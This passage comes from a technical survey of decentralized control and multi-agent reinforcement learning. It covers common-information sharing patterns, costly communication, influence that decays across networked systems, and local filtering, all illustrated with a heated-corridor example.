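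The shortened common information must be enough to predict the expected reward and the data that will become common next. If the average errors in these predictions are ε_r and ε_z, the resulting policy loses at most 2Hε_r + H²ε_z, plus any error in solving the individual steps. Average accuracy is enough because a bad prediction after a very rare history adds little to the loss. Requiring accuracy after every history could make the shortened information exponentially large even when γ is positive.

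Five sharing patterns satisfy the requirements. In each, the belief based on common information is strategy-independent and little information stays private.

| Sharing pattern | What stays private | Extra condition for a team optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares everything at once | Nothing | None |
| Member 1 shares at once, member 2 one step late | Member 2's latest reading | None |
| Member 1 alone controls the state and shares at once, others share d steps late | The others' last d readings | The reward is a sum of terms, each involving one member's action |
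| Nobody controls the state, and all share d steps late | Each member's last d readings | The same |
| Everyone shares one step late | Each member's latest reading | The members' dynamics, observations and rewards are separate |

The delay d must stay constant or grow at most logarithmically with the horizon.

Learning without a model takes quasi-polynomial time and a quasi-polynomial number of trials, both of the form (AO)^(C log(SHO/(γε))/γ⁴). The members collect data about a window by acting at random throughout it. The algorithm can learn how often each private situation occurs and what follows each action, and then calculate the effect of any prescription, so the members do not have to try every one.

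### Equilibrium or team optimum

For these five patterns, the basic guarantee for a team is an approximate Nash equilibrium, which means approximate person-by-person optimality. To reach a team optimum, the coordinator must find the best combination of prescriptions at each step. The value is linear in each member's prescription but usually not concave in all of them together, and finding the maximum is NP-hard for two members. This maximisation is the one-decision problem that Tsitsiklis and Athans studied, and it recurs at every step of the dynamic programme.

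The extra conditions in the table make that step easy. For example, when member 1 has no private information, the team can consider each of member 1's actions and choose member 2's best reply to it separately for each private reading. If each member has two actions and member 2 has ten possible readings, the team evaluates 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 cases instead of 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 pairs of prescriptions.

The condition for one-step delayed sharing requires transitions, observations and rewards all to separate across members. Each member then faces its own POMDP, so no team problem remains. This condition fails in a corridor with leakage. There, sharing all readings and actions one step late gives an approximate person-by-person optimum in quasi-polynomial time, but no comparable guarantee for the team optimum.

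### Choosing what to communicate

A fixed sharing pattern may be wasteful, since members may need to communicate only occasionally. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues studied teams that choose their messages as well as their actions. At each time step, members first receive whatever a fixed baseline pattern provides and decide which of their remaining private observations and actions to send to everyone. They then choose their control actions. Sending information incurs a penalty, and the objective is the total reward minus the total communication penalty.

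The option to communicate does not by itself make a team's problem tractable when its baseline pattern is nonclassical. Liu and colleagues prove this by embedding a hard POMDP in a team of three. Member 1 acts in the POMDP with poor observations. Members 2 and 3 get informative observations of the state, so γ is positive, but they cannot affect the reward. Member 2 also controls an irrelevant bit, which member 3 observes without knowing what member 2 knew, and this makes the pattern nonclassical. Any message carries a penalty of 1, while the total reward never exceeds ½, so a nearly optimal team stays silent and member 1 has to solve the POMDP alone. Finding a policy within ε/H of the optimum is therefore PSPACE-hard for small enough ε.

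A quasiclassical baseline is not enough either, because new messages can create new influence between members. If member 1 sends member 2 an action that member 2 could not previously detect, the action now affects what member 2 knows, but member 2 may not know the information member 1 used to choose it. Three conditions together keep the pattern quasiclassical whatever the members decide to send.

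One of these conditions requires members to choose what to send using only the common information. A smoke detector could send its reading at every step, or at steps fixed by earlier shared data, but it could not decide to send because it had just detected smoke. This is a serious restriction in practice, but it ensures that a member's silence reveals nothing about its private observations. Without the condition, finding the team optimum is NP-hard. In the proof, each member has to send one of two old observations, and either choice gives its partner enough information to earn the full reward. The penalty for sending depends on both choices and on both members' latest private observations, so minimising it is again a one-decision team problem.

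Members must also ignore actions that don't affect the state, and never send them. Otherwise, a member could encode information in such an action and send it later. Liu and colleagues make the penalty depend on this information, which again reproduces the one-decision problem. Dropping this condition alone therefore makes the team optimum NP-hard to find.

The remaining condition is that, for every member, the joint observations of all the others have different distributions under any two different beliefs about the state. Without this condition, finding a policy within ε/H of the optimum is PSPACE-hard. In the proof, member 2 sees the state exactly and controls a bit that member 1 cannot see. Member 1's observations and actions are common information, and member 2's action never affects what member 1 sees, so the baseline is quasiclassical. But the penalty for sending messages is again too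 high, so member 1 still faces a hard POMDP.

The corridor fails this last condition even with perfect thermometers, because two beliefs that differ only in the temperature of room 1 predict the same current readings in all the other rooms.

### Making the belief independent of past policies

Even a quasiclassical team's belief may depend on its past policies. For example, if all readings are shared across the team after one step but actions never are, everyone needs the agreed policy to work out past actions.

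Liu and colleagues remove this dependence by adding such actions to the common information. The members could already calculate these actions, so the optimal value stays the same, but the belief update can now use the action itself instead of the rule that produced it. The new structure is strictly quasiclassical, which means that if one member affects another, the second knows the first's information and action. A procedure then converts the solution into policies for the original team by having each member calculate the missing actions.

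Under the conditions on useless actions and detection, every strictly quasiclassical Dec-POMDP in this framework has strategy-independent beliefs based on common information. Conversely, if the beliefs are strategy-independent and every member remembers its own observations and actions, the structure is strictly quasiclassical, apart from events of probability zero. Strict quasiclassicality, a control-theory condition on who knows what, is thus nearly equivalent to the property that the planning algorithms need.

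The resulting algorithms cover eight baseline patterns. Four are versions of those in Liu and Zhang, and the other four delay or omit the sharing of actions. Planning and learning take quasi-polynomial time, and learning also needs a quasi-polynomial number of trials. These results assume that the one-step choice of prescriptions is tractable. Guaranteeing this requires further restrictions on the model for every pattern except the one in which one member shares immediately and the other shares one step late.

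Liu and colleagues tested the method on two small benchmarks, with one-step delayed sharing as the baseline and 20 random seeds. In Dec-Tiger, two members listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before deciding which to open. In Grid3x3, two robots move around a grid of nine squares. The table gives the average total reward after subtracting a penalty for each item sent, for several penalty sizes.

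| Problem | Baseline only | Price 0.1 | Price 0.05 | Price 0.01 | Full sharing, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, 10 steps | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| Grid3x3, 4 steps | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Grid3x3, 10 steps | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

A lower communication penalty helped in Dec-Tiger, where the result with a penalty of 0.01 was 11 per cent above the baseline. In the last Grid3x3 result, the algorithm learned a policy that was far from optimal, perhaps because the members had much more shared data to compress. Members who share everything without penalty can ignore what they receive, so their optimum must be at least as high as the others. Rewards are never negative, so the optimum for ten steps must also be at least the 0.48 reached in four steps.

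### The linear-quadratic version

In August 2026, You and Zhang adapted the model to LQG teams. They first considered communication plans fixed in advance, which specify who sends what and when, regardless of the readings. If the baseline is not partially nested, the optimal control policy can be nonlinear even under the best plan.

The conditions for preserving partial nestedness resemble those for finite teams. No member may use an action that has no effect on the state. If one does, the optimal policy may be nonlinear, or there may be no optimum, as in Witsenhausen's problem when the second controller learns the first one's action.

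The detection condition is much weaker than in the finite case. An action that changes the state need only affect the next observation of at least one other member. Any leakage in the corridor is enough, because each heater then affects the thermometer next door one step later. So a corridor with one-step delayed sharing meets the linear-quadratic condition, although it fails the finite one.

LQG teams also avoid the hard one-step problem. Once the beliefs are strategy-independent, each step requires solving a convex quadratic problem instead of searching through tables, and Riccati equations give the optimal controls for a fixed plan of when to send. Choosing the plan is still a combinatorial problem, since two members who each decide whether to send at ten different steps have 2²⁰ plans, or about a million. For teams whose members can instead choose messages in response to what they observe,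 You and Zhang obtain a dynamic programme with a smaller state than the full belief, but Riccati equations alone no longer give the solution.

### Measuring how many trials a team needs

How much data a team needs to learn its model is a separate question from how long the computation takes. *On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning*, by Awni Altabaa and Zhuoran Yang, uses a graph to bound the number of trials needed. Each variable in the problem is a node, and an arrow from one to another means that the first directly affects the second. At each time, one looks for the smallest set of variables, observed or hidden, that separates past observations from future ones. Once the values of these variables are known, the past gives no further help in predicting how the system will respond to actions. The bound depends mainly on the number of joint values this set can take.

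In a Dec-POMDP, the separating set is the hidden state. The graph also applies to systems with no obvious state. Suppose a boiler switches on and off at random, warming room A at once and room B five steps later. Past readings in room A help predict room B, so the set must include the last five boiler settings and both temperatures. If each of these seven variables has two values, the set has 128 possible combinations.

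The bound also requires the observations to be informative enough for the learner to estimate these relationships reliably. Altabaa and Yang distinguish what the learner observes from what the members observe when they act. A designer who records all the sensors during training can learn the model well even if the members must later act on their own readings.

This measure is therefore very unlike partial nestedness. In a Dec-POMDP, the hidden state is the same whether members share everything or nothing. The 2002 tiling team has relatively few states, and its combined observations reveal them, so a learner with access to all the observations can estimate the model from a modest amount of data. Computing the best policies remains as hard as before, however. The algorithm behind the bound on trials relies on another procedure to solve such planning problems, and Liu and Zhang point out that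 this procedure is computationally intractable.

### Weak sensors, private histories and many members

The harm done by a weak sensor depends on whether another sensor measures the same thing. If two thermometers in the same room are right 90 and 55 per cent of the time, the joint constant is at least 0.8, and a window of 11 steps brings the expected distance below 0.01. If they are in different rooms, the joint constant is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the window bound rises to about 146,000 steps. If the thermometer in one room is completely broken, the constant is zero and the guarantee no longer applies.

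The original chain has no common history to shorten, only private histories that keep growing. Liu and Zhang's running time is polynomial in the number of private histories, but that number grows exponentially with the number of steps. The members cannot simply shorten their private histories instead, because informative joint observations do not guarantee that a member's own readings will correct its belief.

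Adding members is costly even with good sensors and fast sharing. O and A are products over the members, so with binary observations and actions, OA is 16 for two members and about 10¹² for twenty. A five-step window then has about a million possible contents for two members and 10⁶⁰ for twenty. The bounds grow as follows when each member adds its own part of the state:

| Result | What it provides | Growth with the number of members |
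|---|---|---|
| Liu and Zhang, five patterns | Approximate equilibrium | At least exponential |
| Liu and Zhang, one-step delay and separate members | Approximate team optimum | Polynomial |
| Liu and colleagues, eight patterns | Approximate team optimum, if each step is tractable | At least exponential |
| You and Zhang, LQG | Optimal controls for a fixed plan | Polynomial for each plan, but exponentially many plans |
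| Altabaa and Yang | Bound on trials only | Exponential |
| Jordan and Kamgarpour, separate dynamics | Approximate equilibrium without communication | Not exponential |

The observability constant can also shrink. In a corridor of m rooms, each warm or cold and each with an independent thermometer that is right 90 per cent of the time, the joint constant is 0.8ᵐ. The hardest beliefs to tell apart are that the number of warm rooms is even and that it is odd, because a wrong reading in any one room changes the answer. For 20 rooms, the constant is about 0.0115, and the bound on the window is about a billion steps.

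That figure is far too pessimistic if no heat leaks between the rooms and their starting temperatures are independent. The effect of old information on each room's belief then fades at the rate for γ = 0.8, and 16 steps are enough to bring the expected distance for the whole corridor below 0.01. The general bound doesn't reflect this because it treats the corridor as one large state. With leakage, the rooms can no longer be analysed separately, and a better bound has to use the weak influence between distant rooms.

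## Influence that fades with distance

A heater in room 1 affects room 20 after a delay and, if heat escapes along the way, only weakly. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, use this fading to estimate the value of a large team's policies from nearby information. They assume that each member sees its own state exactly, so they do not address noisy thermometers.

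### The networked model

Each member i has a local state sᵢ and an action aᵢ, both from finite sets. A graph connects members that affect each other directly, and Nᵢ stands for member i together with its neighbours. The next joint state has probability

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s₁′ | s_N₁, a₁) · P₂(s₂′ | s_N₂, a₂) · … · Pₘ(sₘ′ | s_Nₘ, aₘ),

so each member's next state depends only on its neighbourhood's current states and its own action. A member picks its action from its own state alone, possibly at random, and earns a reward rᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) between 0 and r̄. The team maximises the average of these rewards over its members, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. In this section γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, and not the observability constant.

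One example is an epidemic, in which each member is infected or susceptible and its actions are protective measures. The corridor also fits the model if its thermometers are exact and its temperatures are rounded to finitely many levels. Its heaters also warm neighbouring rooms, which the model can account for by letting each transition depend on neighbours' actions.

For fixed policies, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the expected discounted sum of member i's own rewards when the team starts in joint state s with joint action a. Storing Qᵢ as a table takes one entry for each pair of joint state and joint action. With 20 members and binary states and actions, that is 4²⁰, or about a trillion entries.

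The exponential decay property holds with constants c and ρ < 1 if

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s′, a′)| ≤ cρ^(κ+1)

whenever (s, a) and (s′, a′) agree on everyone within κ hops of member i. The bound must hold for every member, every hop radius κ and every choice of local policies.

### Why discounting is enough

Compare two starts that agree within κ hops of member i. A change travels one hop per step, so up to time κ member i's state and action have the same distribution in both cases. After that, its expected reward can differ by at most r̄ at each step. Therefore

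|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s′, a′)| ≤ Σ_{t=κ+1}^∞ γᵗ r̄ = γ^(κ+1) r̄/(1 − γ).

The property holds with ρ = γ and c = r̄/(1 − γ) for any transition probabilities. The proof shows only that the effects of distant changes arrive late, and they may still arrive at full strength.

*Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) applies the property to policies that also use neighbours' states. In the corridor, such policies can let a change travel two rooms per step instead of one, because controller 2 reacts to room 3 at once and the heat from its reaction reaches room 1 one step later. The hop radius needed for a given accuracy then roughly doubles.

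### Truncated value functions

An agent's truncated value function depends only on the states and actions of agents within κ hops. *Causality Meets Locality* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines it by fixing the states and actions of more distant agents at arbitrary values. Qu and colleagues allow any weighted average of the full value function over those distant states and actions. Each value in that average is within cρ^(κ+1) of the true one, so the truncated value is too.

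Truncation also lets member i improve its policy by gradient steps using truncated values only from members within κ hops. The truncated value of a member farther away does not depend on member i's action, so it drops out of member i's gradient.

The guarantee is expensive if it rests on discounting alone. Qᵢ lies between 0 and r̄/(1 − γ), so an error of at most 1 per cent of this range requires γ^(κ+1) ≤ 0.01. This gives the following neighbourhoods:

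| Discount factor | Hop radius κ | Members within κ hops, in a row | Members within κ hops, on a square grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 13 | 85 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 25 | 313 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 87 | 3,785 |
| 0.99 | 458 | 917 | 420,445 |

The table of values grows exponentially with the number of members it covers. With binary states and actions, a radius of 43 covers a row of 87 members and needs 4⁸⁷ entries, or about 2 × 10⁵². A corridor of 20 rooms fits entirely within that radius, so nothing is truncated. A radius of 3 needs only 4⁷ = 16,384 entries, but with γ = 0.9 the error is guaranteed only to be at most 66 per cent of the range.

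Networks that branch are worse because a given radius covers more members. If each member has three neighbours and the graph contains no loops, a radius of 10 covers 3,070 members.

Liang and colleagues reduce the table by tracing each reward backwards and keeping only the state variables that can influence it within κ steps. This doubles the error bound. The reduction helps when local states contain many irrelevant variables, but a room described by one temperature has none to discard.

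### Average reward and the row-sum condition

Many networks run indefinitely, and their operators care about the average reward per step. In this setting, Qᵢ sums the differences between member i's rewards and their long-run average, without discounting to weaken distant effects.

Without discounting, the decay property can fail. Suppose the first member of a row sets its state by a fair coin toss at each step, while every other member copies the previous state of its left-hand neighbour. Each member receives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 otherwise. Changing the first member's state then changes member 20's reward by 1 after 19 steps, and member 200's reward by 1 after 199 steps.

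Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, gave a condition that rules this out. It is a version of a criterion that Roland Dobrushin introduced in the 1960s for systems of many interacting random variables. Let Cᵢⱼ be the largest change in the distribution of member i's next state that a change in member j's current state can cause. For j = i, member i's own action may change as well. The measure of change is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If

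Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ ρ < 1 for every member i,

the decay property holds with rate ρ and c = r̄/(1 − ρ).

The proof uses a bound eⱼ(t) on how much a changed start can affect member j at time t. At the start, eⱼ is 0 for members within κ hops of member i and 1 for all others. Each step of the system replaces the vector e by Ce, which multiplies the largest entry by at most ρ, and eᵢ stays at 0 until step κ + 1. Adding up the possible differences in reward from that step on gives r̄ρ^(κ+1)/(1 − ρ).

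Suppose each room in a corridor is warm or cold. A room's own state and heater can shift the probabilities for its next state by at most 0.4, and each of its two neighbours can shift them by at most 0.1, so the row sum is at most 0.6. On a grid with four neighbours per room, the row sum can reach 0.8, so the condition limits the number of neighbours as well as the strength of each interaction. The copying row has row sums of 1 and fails the condition.

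The condition also limits how much control a member has over its own state. If a heater alone can determine whether its room will be warm, Cᵢᵢ = 1 and the condition fails, even if the neighbouring rooms have no influence. Qu and colleagues found that decay was common in randomly generated rows of ten members, but random transition probabilities rarely give a member such complete control.

When the condition holds, it also improves the discounted bound. The rate becomes γρ and the constant becomes r̄/(1 − γρ). With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, a radius of 3 brings the error below 1 per cent of the value range, whereas discounting alone required a radius of 43. At that smaller radius, the table for a row shrinks to 16,384 entries.

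### A condition that depends on the policy

The row-sum condition assumes that members might change their actions in the worst possible way. Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, take account of what the policy does. They define three matrices:

- Eˢ measures how much a change in one member's state can shift another's next state while all actions stay fixed.
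- Eᵃ measures the effect of a change in one member's action while all states stay fixed.
- Π(π) measures how much a change in one member's state can shift another's choice of action under policy π.

The diagonal entries give each member's effect on itself. A change in member i's state can reach member j directly, or through someone's reaction to it. The total effect in one step is therefore at most the corresponding entry of

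H = Eˢ + EᵃΠ(π).

In their two-member example, member 2's next state equals member 1's action, and member 1's next state doesn't depend on any state or action. The worst-case influence of an action is 1, the maximum. But if member 1 chooses action 1 with probability 0.55 in one state and 0.45 in the other, switching member 1's state shifts the distribution of member 2's next state by only 0.1.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that influence decays whenever the spectral radius of H, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. The powers Hᵗ bound the effect of a change after t steps, and the spectral radius gives their long-run growth rate. The spectral radius is never larger than the largest row sum of H.

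The policy affects how quickly influence fades. Suppose each of the two members' next state copies the other's action, and let α be the shift in each member's action distribution when its state flips. Then H = [0 α; α 0], with spectral radius α. If each member repeats its state as its action, α = 1 and a disturbance passes back and forth forever. If α = 0.1, the effect of a disturbance shrinks tenfold at every step.

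A designer can limit these reactions with a softmax policy, which chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(g(s, a)/τ). The function g scores the actions, and the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. If changing one member's state changes the scores by at most L, the corresponding entry of Π(π) is at most L/(2τ). With L = 1 and τ = 5, the limit is 0.1. Raising τ can lower the reward by an amount of order τ times the logarithm of the number of actions. It also cannot reduce Eˢ, so no temperature satisfies the condition if the spectral radius of Eˢ is 1 or more.

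### Why the constants matter

Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two conditions with

H = [0.6 0; 0.6 0.6].

The second row sums to 1.2, so the row-sum condition fails, but both eigenvalues are 0.6. They conclude that the truncation error falls in proportion to 0.6^(κ+1) and is below 0.01 at κ = 10. The powers of this matrix, however, are

Hᵗ = 0.6ᵗ [1 0; t 1].

The lower-left entry is t · 0.6ᵗ, which is 0.72 at t = 2 and about 0.04 at t = 11. If κ = 10, the sum of the omitted terms gives a bound of about 0.12 times the largest change in reward that one member's state can cause. For the bound to fall below 0.01 times that change, κ must be at least 16.

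The problem can grow with the team. If the same pattern continues along a line of m members, each with entries of 0.6 for itself and its left-hand neighbour, the spectral radius remains 0.6. But the largest row sum of Hᵗ is 1.2ᵗ for every t below m, so the bound grows until t is comparable to m.

The row of copying members is an even clearer case, because its matrix has a spectral radius of 0 although influence travels along the whole row without weakening. The theorem still holds, since its bound is Cλᵗ and C may depend on the number of members. For a row of 20 and λ = 0.5, C must be at least 2¹⁹, or about 524,000. For a large network, a small spectral radius is useful only with a bound on C that does not grow with the network.

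Both conditions also ignore that a reaction can cancel a disturbance. Suppose a member's next state is 1 if its current state and action differ, and 0 if they agree. If the member always chooses the action equal to its state, its next state is always 0, so any disturbance disappears after one step. Yet Eˢ, Eᵃ and Π(π) all equal 1, which gives H = 2. Similarly, a heater that corrects the temperature of its room reduces the effect of a disturbance, but its reaction counts as additional influence in H.

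### Local values without local optimal policies

Qu, Wierman and Li note that their property concerns the value of given policies, not the optimal solution. A team can have local values and still need information that its members lack. Suppose member 1's state is a new coin toss at every step, and member 2 earns a reward at the next step if its action matches the coin. No value in this team depends on anyone more than one hop away. But if member 2 sees only its own state, it can only guess, and it succeeds half the time. If it could see member 1's state, it would always succeed.

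Finding the best local policies can also be hard. Qu, Lin and colleagues describe a network in which each member repeatedly chooses a colour without looking at any state, and earns a reward of 1 if its colour differs from all its neighbours' colours. The average reward can reach its maximum of 1 only if the network has a colouring in which no neighbours match. Deciding whether such a colouring exists is NP-hard with three or more colours.

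They take this as evidence that the decay property cannot hold in general for average reward. However, the construction has the property, and the difficulty lies entirely in choosing the policies. The team's starting state and actions stop affecting rewards after three steps, and no member's value depends on anyone beyond its neighbours.

Members that improve local policies can also stop at a poor joint choice, as in the coordination games described earlier. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* that gradient steps can lead to such a choice even in a system with only one state, where locality of the values is not an issue.

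### How the optimal linear controller looks around

In 2002, Bassam Bamieh, Fernando Paganini and Munther Dahleh showed that when identical linear systems repeat along a line or grid and costs are quadratic, the optimal controller's gains fall off exponentially with distance. They split the state into waves, each of which becomes a separate, small control problem.

Take an infinitely long corridor with exact thermometers, a = 0.6, b = 0.1 and a heating price of r = 1. If the temperature errors follow the pattern cos(θi) along the rooms, one step without heating multiplies the whole pattern by m = 0.6 + 0.2 cos θ. The optimal controller removes a fraction k of the pattern before the heat leaks, where k is the positive solution of

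m²k² + k − m² = 0.

If all rooms are too warm by the same amount, k is about 0.49. If they are alternately too warm and too cold, k is only 0.16, because leakage will even out much of the difference for free. Converting the patterns back into rooms gives

uᵢ = −0.322 xᵢ − 0.084 (xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₊₁) + …,

where the gains for all rooms farther away are about 0.001 or less. A central controller therefore makes almost no use of anything beyond the adjacent rooms. If each heater reacts only to its own room, the best gain is about 0.36, and a one-degree disturbance in one room costs 1.347 instead of 1.322. The loss is about 2 per cent.

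Later work extended this result to irregular networks. Nader Motee and Ali Jadbabaie treated infinite spatially distributed systems in 2008, though Zhou and Matias note that later work qualified part of the 2008 argument. Sungho Shin and colleagues proved in 2023 that the optimal gains on finite graphs decay with distance, and that a controller can ignore the small, distant gains and still be nearly optimal.

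Zhou and Matias themselves proved decay in both time and distance. They consider how the optimally controlled system responds to a disturbance at one member. At distance d and after t steps, the size of the response is at most

Cρ^(t + c·max(d − vt, 0)),

where v is the greatest distance that a direct coupling in the dynamics or the cost can span. The response fades with time everywhere, and is smaller still at places that a disturbance moving v hops per step would not yet have reached. On networks where the number of members within κ hops grows only polynomially in κ, the necessary communication range and memory grow with the logarithm of the required accuracy. They do not grow with the number of members. Zhou and Matias use System Level Synthesis to turn these responses into local controllers.

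Besides local coupling, this result requires that the system remain equally easy to stabilise as the network grows, and that its costs still reflect any unstable behaviour. For example, if the rooms overheat without control and only room 1 has a heater, each added room makes the corridor harder to stabilise, even though heat still moves only between neighbours.

### When other members' states are worthless

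In some coupled systems, each local controller can act on only the states it observes without any loss of performance. McCurdy, Collins and Jensen (2026), in *Conditions for Complete Decentralization of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, call the optimal controller completely decentralised if every action depends only on the states its own local controller can observe. The solution to the centralised problem has this property without the designer imposing it.

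For example, suppose two states change continuously according to

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + u₁,  dx₂/dt = −x₁ + x₂ + u₂,

and the cost is the integral of x₁² + x₂² + u₁² + u₂². The optimal feedback is u = −Px, where P solves the Riccati equation

AᵀP + PA − P² + I = 0.

The couplings of +1 and −1 cancel in A + Aᵀ, so P = pI is a solution if 2p − p² + 1 = 0. This gives p = 1 + √2, so each controller sets uᵢ = −2.41xᵢ and would gain nothing from seeing the other state.

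McCurdy and colleagues show that when the two members have separate costs, complete decentralisation is possible if the couplings have opposite signs and the two states' effects on themselves have the same sign. They compare this to predators and prey in a fish tank. If someone adds too many predators, the prey decline, which reduces the predators and helps correct the mistake. The cost weights must also satisfy two exact equations, so a small change in the weights makes the other state useful again.

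Heat exchange has couplings of the same sign. For diffusion around a ring, McCurdy and colleagues prove that no choice of separate costs for the individual members makes the optimal controller completely decentralised. Complete decentralisation becomes possible if the cost also penalises differences between neighbours. The corridor calculation suggests that this is because, with separate costs, a heater should correct a shared error more strongly than an alternating one, and it needs its neighbours' temperatures to tell them apart. The extra penalty calls for a stronger correction of alternating errors, and with the right weight the best correction is the same for every pattern.

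### Decay in nonlinear control

The wave method and the Riccati equation both require linear dynamics. Grüne and Sperl (2026), in *Decaying Sensitivity of the Zero Solution*, proved a first result for nonlinear systems. Each member has its own dynamics, dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(xᵢ, uᵢ), so only the quadratic cost couples the members. Two members are neighbours if the cost contains a product of their states.

Every member starts at its target except one, which starts at x₀. Assume that suitable controls can bring the system back to its target exponentially fast. Then the optimal trajectory of a member d hops away has a total size over time of at most

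S · 2^(−d/q) · |x₀|, with q = ⌈S⌉²,

where S depends on the cost and on how easily the members can return to their targets.

The proof divides the network into shells at increasing distance from the disturbed member. The optimal cost limits the total movement across all shells. Among any q successive shells, at least one therefore accounts for at most 1/⌈S⌉ of the movement. Members beyond that shell move only in response to it, because staying still would otherwise be optimal for them. Their response is at most S/2 times the movement in that shell, so the total movement at least halves every q hops.

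This guarantee is numerically very weak. If the cost couples any members, S is always greater than 4, so q is at least 25. The effect is guaranteed to fall below 1 per cent of the initial disturbance only after more than 200 hops. Grüne and Sperl present the theorem as a first step, and it does not cover the corridor, where the dynamics themselves connect the rooms.

### Slow decay and no decay

Even in a linear system, decay can be too slow to be useful. Suppose the corridor loses no heat, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, so that a uniform temperature error never disappears by itself. The wave calculation shows how the price of heating then affects the optimal gains:

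| Price of heating r | Long-run reduction in gain per room | Rooms for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 5.9 | about 3 |
| 100 | factor of 2.0 | about 7 |
| 10,000 | factor of 1.25 | about 21 |

When the penalty r on heating is high, the controllers correct errors slowly, which gives heat more time to spread. The correction time grows roughly with √r, and heat spreads a distance proportional to the square root of time. The range of useful information therefore grows with r^(1/4), without an upper limit. When r is 10,000, a controller at one end of a 20-room corridor has reason to consider information from nearly every room.

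A shared constraint can remove decay altogether. Suppose the heaters can only move heat around, so their actions must add up to zero, and the team wants to minimise the sum of (xᵢ + uᵢ)². The best action is

uᵢ = −xᵢ + (x₁ + … + xₘ)/m.

Each heater needs the average temperature of the whole corridor, in which the room next door has the same weight as the room at the far end. With 20 rooms, each of the other 19 has a gain of 0.05. A controller that uses temperatures from only one room to each side leaves out 17 rooms with a combined gain of 0.85. The constraint connects every heater directly to every other, so physical distance no longer determines which rooms' information matters.

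## Whether nearby observations are enough when the state is hidden

When members influence each other only weakly, those who see their own states exactly can ignore much of the network. But if the thermometers are noisy, the best estimate of a room's temperature may depend on readings from distant rooms, even if each room affects only those nearby.

### How distant rooms become correlated

Suppose the room temperatures in a corridor start out independent. After one step, rooms 1 and 3 have both received heat from room 2, so their temperatures are correlated. After t steps, rooms up to 2t apart are correlated, so in a corridor of 20 rooms every pair is correlated after ten steps. A high reading in room 20 then gives slight information about the temperature in room 1.

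Observations can create further correlations. If a meter measures only the total heat in two rooms, reading it makes the rooms' temperatures dependent, because a high total and a cold first room imply a warm second room. In *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, Boyen and Koller (2013) give a small, sparsely connected network in which all the variables are correlated by the third time step, or by the second if one extra variable is observed. They conclude that an exact belief almost never splits into independent parts unless the system itself does.

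The correlations may still be weak. For example, in an infinitely long corridor with the heaters off, independent disturbances, a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the long-run correlation is 0.21 between adjacent rooms, 0.06 between rooms two apart and 0.02 between rooms three apart.

### Beliefs in separate pieces

Boyen and Koller propose ignoring weak correlations. Their method updates the belief for one step, replaces the result with a product of separate beliefs about each part of the system, and repeats. For rooms that are each warm or cold, the product needs only one number per room.

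Each replacement introduces an error, and these errors could build up, but Boyen and Koller prove that randomness in the system keeps the expected error bounded. Let μ be the smallest amount of probability that the next-state distributions of any two current states have in common. One transition reduces the relative entropy between the exact and approximate beliefs to at most 1 − μ times its previous value, and a new observation does not increase it on average. If each replacement adds at most ε to the relative entropy, its expected value therefore never exceeds ε/μ.

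This bound gets worse as the system grows. A room that stays warm or cold with probability 0.75 at each step has μ = 0.5, which limits the total to 2ε. If 20 such independent rooms are treated as one system, μ falls to about 0.018 and the limit rises to 56ε. Boyen and Koller obtain a much better rate for systems made of weakly interacting parts, which depends on how strongly the parts interact. In tests on two practical networks, their method was orders of magnitude faster than exact updating and only slightly less accurate.

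Particle filters have a similar problem with size. They simulate many copies of the system and give more weight to those that fit the latest readings. If a simulated room matches its reading half the time, only about one copy in a million matches in all 20 rooms. The number of copies needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of rooms. This is a problem for weather models, which can have ten million dimensions.

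Rebeschini and van Handel (2013), in *Can local particle filters beat the curse of dimensionality?*, avoid this by dividing the network into blocks. Their filter moves all the copies forward one step and then treats the blocks as independent. It reweights each block using only the readings from that block. For members J in block K, the error is at most

α|J| [exp(−β₁ d(J, ∂K)) + exp(β₂ k)/√N],

where d(J, ∂K) is the distance from J to the block's edge, k is the size of the largest block, and α, β₁ and β₂ are constants. The first term comes from ignoring correlations between blocks, and the second from using a limited number of copies. Larger blocks reduce the first term for members far from an edge but increase the second. With β₂ = 1, enlarging the blocks from five rooms to ten takes about 22,000 times as many copies to keep the second term the same.

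None of these quantities depends on elapsed time or the total number of members. The bound holds for every sequence of readings, but it requires each member's next state to depend only weakly on all current states, including its own, which excludes rooms that hold their temperature for a long time. Sensors must also be noisy enough that no reading rules out a state.

Controllers using the block filter still have to communicate. Simulating a room at the edge of a block requires the simulated temperature next door, so neighbouring blocks have to exchange copies at every step. Information from a distant reading can still reach a controller this way, passing from one block to the next.

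### How far to share readings

For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the Kalman filter predicts each temperature and then corrects the prediction by a weighted sum of the differences between actual and predicted readings. The weights, called Kalman gains, show directly how much a distant reading affects the estimate.

*Sparsity and Spatial Localization Measures for Spatially Distributed Systems* (2014) shows that, for a broad class of linear systems whose couplings weaken with distance, the gains of optimal quadratic controllers also weaken with distance. The Kalman filter solves the dual of the control problem, with noise variances in place of cost weights, so similar results apply to its gains. In the corridor just described, with disturbances and thermometer noise each of variance 1, a room's estimate gives a weight of 0.547 to its own thermometer, 0.015 to each neighbour's and 0.001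 to each of those two rooms away.

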